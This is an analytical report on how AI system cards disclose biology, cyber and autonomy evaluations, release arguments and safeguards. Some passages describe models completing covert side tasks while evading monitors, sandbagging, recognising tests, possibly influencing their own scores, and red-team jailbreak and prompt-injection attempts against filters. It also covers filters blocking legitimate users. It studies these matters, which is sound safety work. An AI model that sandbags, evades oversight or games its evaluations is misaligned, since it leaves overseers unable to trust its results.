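### The case for keeping questions private

Developers worry that published questions and prompts could help attackers, or that later models will train on them (contamination). OpenAI had a related problem with o3, which could search the web during a test and might find the answers. For some tests, OpenAI therefore plotted only the results from runs without browsing.

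STREAM allows for these worries in several ways, one of which is to let developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about modifying a pathogen. They remove the names of the pathogen and the trait, but leave in the instructions, the type of laboratory and the four things a full answer must contain. They also note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. OpenAI published redacted questions in a 2024 study of whether its models could help people create biological threats, so the approach is practical.

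Contamination is a weaker argument against publishing just one question, because the developer can leave that question out of later scores. This would remove about 0.3% of a 350-question test, and only about 3% of a 33-question test.

If material is too dangerous to publish even in part, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the card. STREAM does not penalise a card for omitting sensitive details if the developer does this.

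Redacted questions are useful because readers can still see what the model had to do when the pathogen's name is removed. A statement from an outside body is less useful, because it can assure readers that the testers worked competently but doesn't show another team how to do the same. A card that relies on such statements could get credit on several criteria without helping anyone build a better test.

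### Audit cards

Besides the details of a test, readers may want to know who ran it and what the testers had to work with. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for this information in *Audit Cards*, which a developer could publish separately or add to a system card. They based the checklist on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviews with ten experts.

An audit card covers six subjects:

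- **Who** the testers are, including their expertise and background.
- **What** they tested, and when the results will be out of date.
- **How** they tested it, and how readers should interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources**: which version of the model they could use, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity**: who chose and paid the testers, and any conflicts of interest.
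- **Review**: whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

For all of these, the testers should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. STREAM already covers much of the third subject. The main additions are access and integrity, which affect how much readers can trust a reassuring result. Testers who can only send prompts to a finished product may find nothing because its filters stopped them, and those who hope for another contract from the developer have a reason to be lenient.

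Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each subject, from 0 for no information to 2 for thorough reporting. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, 1.15 for how they examined it, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Only seven reports gave any details of the testers' access or resources. Three touched on integrity, mostly to describe the terms for people who supplied human baselines rather than for the testers. None stated what would make its results out of date.

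The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was. For example, a report could get full marks on review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so differences within one company could be as large as those between companies.

The interviews suggest some reasons for the gaps. Outside testers depend on developers to grant them access voluntarily, and testing can be so chaotic that they struggle to record how much time they spent. The rules at the time gave little reason to report more. Of 21 laws, policies and other governance documents the researchers examined, only two required or recommended reporting on access and resources, and only eight on integrity.

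### A biology section from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how one of the three companies now reports its biology tests. Both names refer to the same model, with one set of safeguards for general use (Fable) and another for vetted customers (Mythos).

Threat relevance is a strong point. Anthropic links each test to one of two danger thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic also defines a notable score for each automated test. For two long tasks about obtaining a virus, that score is 80%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%.

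Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are compared with the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. In 2025, OpenAI reported a human average of 40% for its version of the test. The two human averages probably differ mostly because of the answer format, so a human score is of little use unless the developer also names the version.

Anthropic had changed its setup for this test to suit newer models, and it published scores from before and after. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old setup and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, which reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and readers can see why from the card's confidence intervals for the new scores. The Claude 4 card had no labeled confidence intervals for this test.

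The most detailed entry is for a task that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what they represent. It must predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic lists the time limit (two hours), the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes (one million), the number of attempts (eight), and the available hardware and software. It compares the results with those of 57 machine learning and biology specialists from the US job market, who were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

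Because the card gave these details as well as the scores, outsiders could find a possible weakness in the test. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, compares the cost of a million tokens, about $50, with the wages of the human specialists. It estimates that the specialists had two to ten times the model's resources, and suggests that a larger budget might have improved the model's scores. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but they want to see how its results change as the budget grows.

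Other parts of the section still fall short of STREAM. It includes no sample question, and for details of the older tests Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards, which would earn no credit under the single-document rule. Anthropic is also inconsistent about which version it tested. Its summary of the findings states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but a few pages later it explains that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, because the final one refused some of the questions. Readers therefore can't be sure which version scored 58% on the virology test.

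Anthropic also does not say which combination of results would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. Reed and colleagues had made the same point about the Claude 4 card, which had a mark for each test but did not show how the marks added up to a decision. A firm rule may be hard to write because so much of the evidence now depends on judgement. Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and then rated it from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The first version of STREAM does not cover such exercises. Many benchmarks are becoming too easy for the best models, so a standard that applies only to benchmarks covers less and less of the evidence behind a decision.

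The other large developers often divide the information between documents, which avoids repetition but makes gaps harder to notice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to separate safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for example, explains that the company developed its threat scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgement, and acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. A grader who read only the model card could miss this. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card, for a model specialised in biology, leaves out results from other fields because the model's abilities there are similar to those of GPT-5.5, so readers need the GPT-5.5 card as well.

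Reporting on outside testers is also uneven. Outside organisations helped to design the biology tests for Mythos 5.1 and took part in some of the exercises. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, however, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it did have outsiders examine other risks, such as autonomy. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and SecureBio published its own findings. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment. Most of the reports scored by Staufer and colleagues left out this kind of detail about access.

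## How cards argue from test results to release decisions

A developer that has described its tests in full still has to explain why the results make it safe to release the model. For dangerous capabilities, the usual argument has four premises:

1. The test measures the dangerous ability, or a skill that the dangerous ability requires.
2. The testers' elicitation brought out nearly all of the model's skill.
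3. The model scored below a threshold.
4. A model that scores below the threshold poses an acceptable risk.

If all four premises hold, the developer can release the model without special protection against that danger. Developers seldom set out the whole argument. They tend to give the score and the conclusion, but the score supports only the third premise.

The argument works best when the test is much easier than the real task, because a low score can then rule out the danger, though a high score leaves the question open. Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations.

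### High scores and missing thresholds

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on AI Lab Watch, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results and then called their models safe without saying why. His main example was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them at its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearly saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, according to Stein-Perlman, o3 matched or beat human experts.

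The scores are a little less alarming than that summary suggests. Although o3 easily beat the human average on the virology questions, none of OpenAI's models reached the experts' consensus score on either the laboratory-protocol test or the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI could have argued that a model is not dangerous until it matches several experts working together. That argument would have been debatable, since the High threshold is about helping novices, but readers could have assessed it. OpenAI did treat the margin as thin, and later said that in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

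Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not yet reliably get someone through the hardest stages of making a weapon. As AI Lab Watch points out, it didn't give human scores for comparison or say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its Claude 4 tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. It also noted repeatedly that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous and had released it with stronger safeguards.

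The cybersecurity evaluations had the same problem. Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, but didn't say what score would be sufficient. Its research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of them without using the internet. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, where an earlier model had solved none. For three larger practice networks, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than the earlier model, which had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind also gave no threshold, but its cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right.

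AI Lab Watch also found that Anthropic dropped a warning from one card to the next. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning the earlier judgement.

Stein-Perlman mainly wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. STREAM, the reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests, includes the same request. His examples concern what the companies wrote, so they don't show that any of these models was dangerous.

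### How far elicitation can move a score

A score can change a great deal while the model stays the same.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran one test, METR the other |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research skill | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | The higher score allows several attempts |
| A set of cybersecurity tests on a Meta model | 5% | 100% | Outside researchers improved the elicitation |
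| Speeding up a program, Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times | 427 times | Anthropic used an experimental scaffold |

The first three cases come from AI Lab Watch, which chose them as bad examples, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. When Anthropic ran part of it, Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model and ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

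Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but the teams might also have allowed different amounts of time or computing power, or combined the results of several attempts differently. Anthropic could have settled the question in a sentence. If an ordinary user could reproduce METR's conditions, the higher score is the one that matters for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the conditions too.

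The first Google DeepMind score is based on one attempt and the second on several. If the score were a simple success rate, a model that succeeded with probability *p* on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.15, eight attempts would raise the rate to about 73%. The first score matters more to someone who wants a reliable assistant, but the second is usually more relevant to a release decision because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. The second score can overstate the danger, though, if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked.

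Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. It reasoned that a developer could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one with little effort. But it allowed only one attempt in its AI research tests on later models. It had become stricter again by February 2026, when it ran each autonomy test 30 times on Claude Opus 4.6 and in most cases reported the best score.

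The second premise fails most clearly in the Meta example. Meta concluded from its tests that its model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. The conclusion was correct, but the tests could not have supported it, because other researchers raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%.

The program-speed test shows that a developer's own results can also surprise it. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about eight hours to make the program 200 times faster and about forty hours to make it 300 times faster. With the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), Opus 4.6's best result was equivalent to just under a day of human work. With the experimental scaffold, it was equivalent to more than a week. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance.

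### When models outgrow the tests

The third premise no longer held for many of the tests in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card. The model scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the threshold of 22%, which was the experts' average. It was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. It scored 60% on a test of unusual biological knowledge, compared with 14% for biologists with PhDs who tried some of the questions. Anthropic said it did not know what score on this last test would be worrying, and warned that gradual gains could make it hard to notice when a model became dangerous.

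In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in the public Cybench set when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic said its tests could no longer track progress. Anthropic's safety framework had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so the company could not argue that the model fell below one.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the autonomy tests for AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. But it narrowly failed the test for a lower level, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems when the threshold was 22.5. This would be unlikely to happen if the tests measured one ability on one scale, so either they measure different skills or some of the thresholds are in the wrong place.

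Tests with human participants still gave some reassurance about biology. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. People who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6 on average. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated fewer than 4.5 errors as an important warning. It now lowered that limit to 1.8, which it said, after further analysis and expert advice, better matched the obstacles people would face in practice. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both limits, but users of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had made 5.6 errors, close to the old limit and far from the new one. Because Anthropic published both limits, readers can see that the change made the models look safer.

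The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful, but its users had three days for the task, while Opus 4.5's users had four.

The fourth premise is the hardest to support, as Anthropic admitted. It said it had a limited understanding of who might build such weapons, which abilities they lacked and how a model's skills would translate into real harm, partly because some of the relevant information is restricted. A developer in that position can measure a model carefully and still not know where to set the threshold.

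### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it asked 16 of its technical employees whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In its summary of the autonomy results, Anthropic reports that none of them thought so and that it based its decision primarily on this survey.

A few pages later, the card shows that the first answers were different. Eleven people thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought that Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

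METR examined the same survey in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The risk report in question is a separate document from the card, but it relied on the same 16 answers. METR had access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found several weaknesses:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher.
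- Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that it pressed them hard, but people may give safer answers in a conversation than on a form.
- One of the five never directly answered the question again, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the risk report.
- The survey's title and wording told staff that it was about ruling out a higher safety level, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
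- METR's own trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had said no at the start, up to about 17% of the staff could hold the opposite view (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). In the actual first answers, 31% of the 16 held that view. A precise estimate of staff opinion still wouldn't show whether the staff were right.

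METR also thought Anthropic had asked about the wrong danger, or at least too narrow a one. AI could greatly speed up research that people still direct, and this might bring many of the same risks as full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

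Staff surveys can also overestimate how much a model helps. When Anthropic asked employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In comments Anthropic printed in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR said it suspected the employees had overestimated.

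### Releasing a model above a threshold

Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it wrote the report on sabotage risk that the framework would have required for a model above it. The case for release then becomes that the model would be acceptably safe even if it had the ability in question, and the developer no longer tries to prove that the model lacks it.

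Anthropic uses this argument for CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In the September card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has. The case for release then depends on filters, access controls, monitoring and protection against model theft. With these in place, Anthropic considers the risk low but "still not negligible".

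OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cybersecurity and said that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks. GPT-6 Astra then reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which OpenAI defines by what a model can do rather than by a fixed test score. A model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and its *Safety overview* (2026) cites much stronger protection against harmful cyber actions. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

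A developer that assumes a model is dangerous doesn't need an exact test score, but it does need good evidence that its safeguards work. A mistake about the safeguards matters more if the model really is dangerous.

### Deciding that a model is below CB-2

Anthropic still uses the older kind of argument for CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The automated tests alone would not have shown that Mythos 5.1 falls below this threshold. The model matched the best human participants on the RNA design task, and it did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

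The decision therefore depended on people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts found that the model rarely produced original ideas and kept returning to the same design. Its assessments were too optimistic until challenged, and it made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, some off by a factor of ten or more.

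In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Those teams did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

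This bears directly on CB-2, which is about replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, but noted that specialists still caught details the model missed. Five teams are too few to show how large that advantage is, and protecting crops is a different job from designing a weapon. Still, the exercise is evidence against the conclusion, and Anthropic did not explain how much weight it gave this evidence.

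The second premise is also in doubt here, because most of the experts used the earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in that version and the released model, but it suspects that the weaknesses behind its verdict are somewhat worse in the earlier version. It says this difference modestly reduces its confidence. It gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than weaker models have, which limits the damage if the verdict is wrong.

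### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates alignment risk, the danger that its models will cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. No single test measures this. The company makes a series of claims, for example that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and then chooses a word for the overall risk.

The rating for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was "very low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the card for those models, which had mistakenly said "low". In July, Anthropic used the rating in its card for Claude Opus 5, arguing that the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning traits. Comparing a new model with one already in use saves work, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one.

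In August, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It said that incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The September card keeps the "low" rating, but its section on alignment risk gives no probability for either term, so readers can't tell how big the change was.

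That section reports results from LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a covert side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings. Anthropic argues that little has changed, because Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor, the one in use when it was released. On this account, both the model's ability to hide and the company's monitoring have improved. The argument is reasonable for comparing risk over time. But Anthropic uses it to support the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and a better monitor doesn't reduce a model's abilities.

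### Models that recognise a test

All of these arguments assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 30% of the test scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognised no tests, it would have only about a 3% chance of getting through ten independent scenarios without misbehaving, so a clean result would be strong evidence against this kind of misalignment. If it recognised 90% of them, that chance would be about 74%, and a clean result would be very weak evidence.

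Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could not draw a useful conclusion about Opus 4.6's alignment because the model recognised so many of the tests. An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent awareness of a test, then repeated some of its own experiments, including a set of biology questions. Unlike reading what the model writes, this method can address awareness that the model never mentions.

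Apollo has also tested OpenAI's models and counted how often their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. According to the news site Forkast, this happened in 43% of samples for an early version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast later reported 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The test conditions may have differed between models. A fall could also mean either that a model recognised fewer tests or that it wrote about them less. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about behaviour in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

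The November card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's further finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Each finding makes the other more serious, because those monitors are one of the main ways to detect that a model suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic's staff, short of time, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its scores. It judged this risk to be low for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. Some of that evidence comes from the same kind of testing, so it can't fully rule out the risk.

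### The case for expert judgement

Developers can reply that critics treat each test as if it alone had to justify the release. At Anthropic, specialist teams gather evidence from automated tests, trials with people, outside experts and everyday use. A separate internal team criticises their report, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework decide. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions of the model and used the highest scores, which should make it harder to miss an ability. It also said that it may have to rely more on experts to judge long and complex work, as it already does for biological risk.

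A model that passes every short test may still be unable to plan a month of research, and people who work with it all day are likely to notice. A fixed threshold can also become outdated within months. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that Anthropic's system for making release decisions had broken down. He still agreed with the release and considered every other company's system worse.

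Readers can't retrace a judgement as they can a calculation. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic dropped the automated AI research tests and relied mainly on its staff's daily use of the model. It also changed the threshold, which in the September card is either replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speeding up AI progress. The first condition is much harder to meet than replacing an entry-level researcher, while the second covers the danger that METR thought the earlier risk report had missed. Anthropic says it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, but it removed many of the measurements behind this claim from the public version of its risk report.

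Outsiders can partly check such a judgement. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and found it below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most open-ended reasoning. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and said it was not verifying whether the company had met any particular threshold.

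Developers can also make their judgement easier to challenge by stating which tests they based it on. The contents page of the GPT-6.2 card lists the tests that OpenAI used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". Some tests are too new or too small to provide strong evidence. One example is Bio-Probe, an "exploratory" test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments (OpenAI, quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Labels like these address one of Stein-Perlman's complaints, though readers still need to know what result would have changed the decision.

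Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers solved in the past. Anthropic says that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Outsiders can't run the test because it uses the company's private code and messages. But the 85% threshold is public, so if a later model reaches it and Anthropic still says the model can't replace its researchers, the company will have to explain why.

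## What cards disclose about safeguards, failures and incidents

A developer that treats its model as dangerous has to show that its safeguards work. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes filters that monitor for misuse, refusals trained into the model, and trusted access, which gives vetted customers the same model with fewer restrictions.

### Filters against cyberattacks

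Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's conversations for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity rather than its words, checks all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account. Most ordinary traffic therefore never reaches the second check, which is slower and uses more compute.

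Anthropic trained these filters on harmful exchanges and on variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then added new attacks generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

When the filters block a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The filters triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber skill tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

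Anthropic also explains that it lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

The filters caught essentially everything in Anthropic's fixed set of harmful cyber requests, which mainly shows that they can handle attacks the developer already knows about. Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker that can send up to 400 requests, learns which ones the filters block, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program checks whether the attacker reached a concrete goal inside a sealed environment. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5.

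Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the others. No successes in 100 attempts is good evidence, but if the questions were a random sample, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

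Filters also block legitimate users. Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding much less often than Fable 5 did, but more often than Opus 5. Anthropic measured this on samples of real traffic and used a language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive, so the result depends partly on that model's classifications.

Error rates can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic presented this as a reduction in false alarms, which suggests most of the original biology fallbacks interrupted harmless questions.

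One result in the September card shows how a safeguard against one danger can increase another. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection during coding tasks. With the defences designed for such attacks switched off, about 57% of attempts succeeded. The cyber filter passed about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among these. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the filter may have kept the most aggressive attacks from reaching it. With the prompt injection defences on, the overall success rate fell to 12.8%.

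### Refusals and trusted access

Refusals are a safeguard built into the model itself, and Anthropic tested them with the extra filters off. It ran the tests through its API, which other companies use to build products, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where the model has standing instructions on how to behave.

| Result for Fable 5.1 | API, without instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless answer | 94.67% | 99.53% |
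| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations that the model handled well throughout | 84% | 100% |

Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to about 5.3% of harmful requests through the API and 0.5% on claude.ai. A company that builds on the API therefore needs good instructions or filters of its own. Fable 5.1 did worse on the API than Opus 5, which responded harmlessly to 96.34% of requests, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of Fable 5.1's failures were responses that discouraged drug use but included practical details.

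Anthropic explains less about trusted access, describing what its programmes unlock but not which checks an applicant must pass. It gives life scientists looser biological filters through one verification programme, and plans to do the same for cybersecurity specialists through another.

OpenAI also safeguards GPT-6 Astra with trained refusals, automatic classifiers, and later detection of accounts that misuse the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover the model's own refusals, and the classifiers provide further protection. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra is better than Sol at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

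### What another developer could build

A rival could adopt the rule about source code and compiled programs from Anthropic's card, which explains the reason for it. It could also build a similar automated attacker, since Anthropic describes the attacker's budget, the feedback it gets and how a program confirms success. But the rival would have to write its own tasks, so its scores would not be comparable with Anthropic's.

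The two-stage filter is harder to copy because Anthropic leaves out the amount of training data, the blocking threshold, the running cost and the designs it tried and dropped. Withholding the threshold makes sense, since attackers could use it, but the security reason for withholding the running cost or the failed designs is less obvious. A competent team could still probably build a basic version by combining Anthropic's description of the filter with its published research on constitutional classifiers, on which the filter is based. OpenAI also added classifiers that read a model's internal activity for GPT-5.6, so two leading companies now consider the idea worth using.

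Refusal training is the hardest safeguard to copy from the cards. Anthropic reports the results in detail but says little about how it trained the model to refuse. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to "new training techniques for model robustness", which isn't enough information for anyone to repeat it.

### The Fable 5 safeguard that users could not see

The original card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, announced a safeguard that made the model less effective at work on frontier language models, such as building systems to train them or designing the chips they run on. The model would still answer, but Anthropic said in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that this safeguard, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity, would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked,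 and giving it a small amount of extra training.

In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to restrict this work because it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally strong protections. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard was meant to enforce that rule against those most willing to break it.

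That explains only the restriction. Anthropic explained the secrecy in a later statement, which Willison also quotes. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, and that it had wanted to release Fable 5 both quickly and safely.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls the original plan a serious mistake and reports that users objected strongly and Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. Requests of this kind would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be able to see the switch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

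The card was useful in one respect, because critics could object to the safeguard only once Anthropic had disclosed it. But a general warning in a card of 319 pages, by jc-aiwiki's count, does not help a user whose code has just come out worse than it should have. It would not have helped independent testers much either. Those measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have tested the weakened version without knowing it, and might have underestimated the model.

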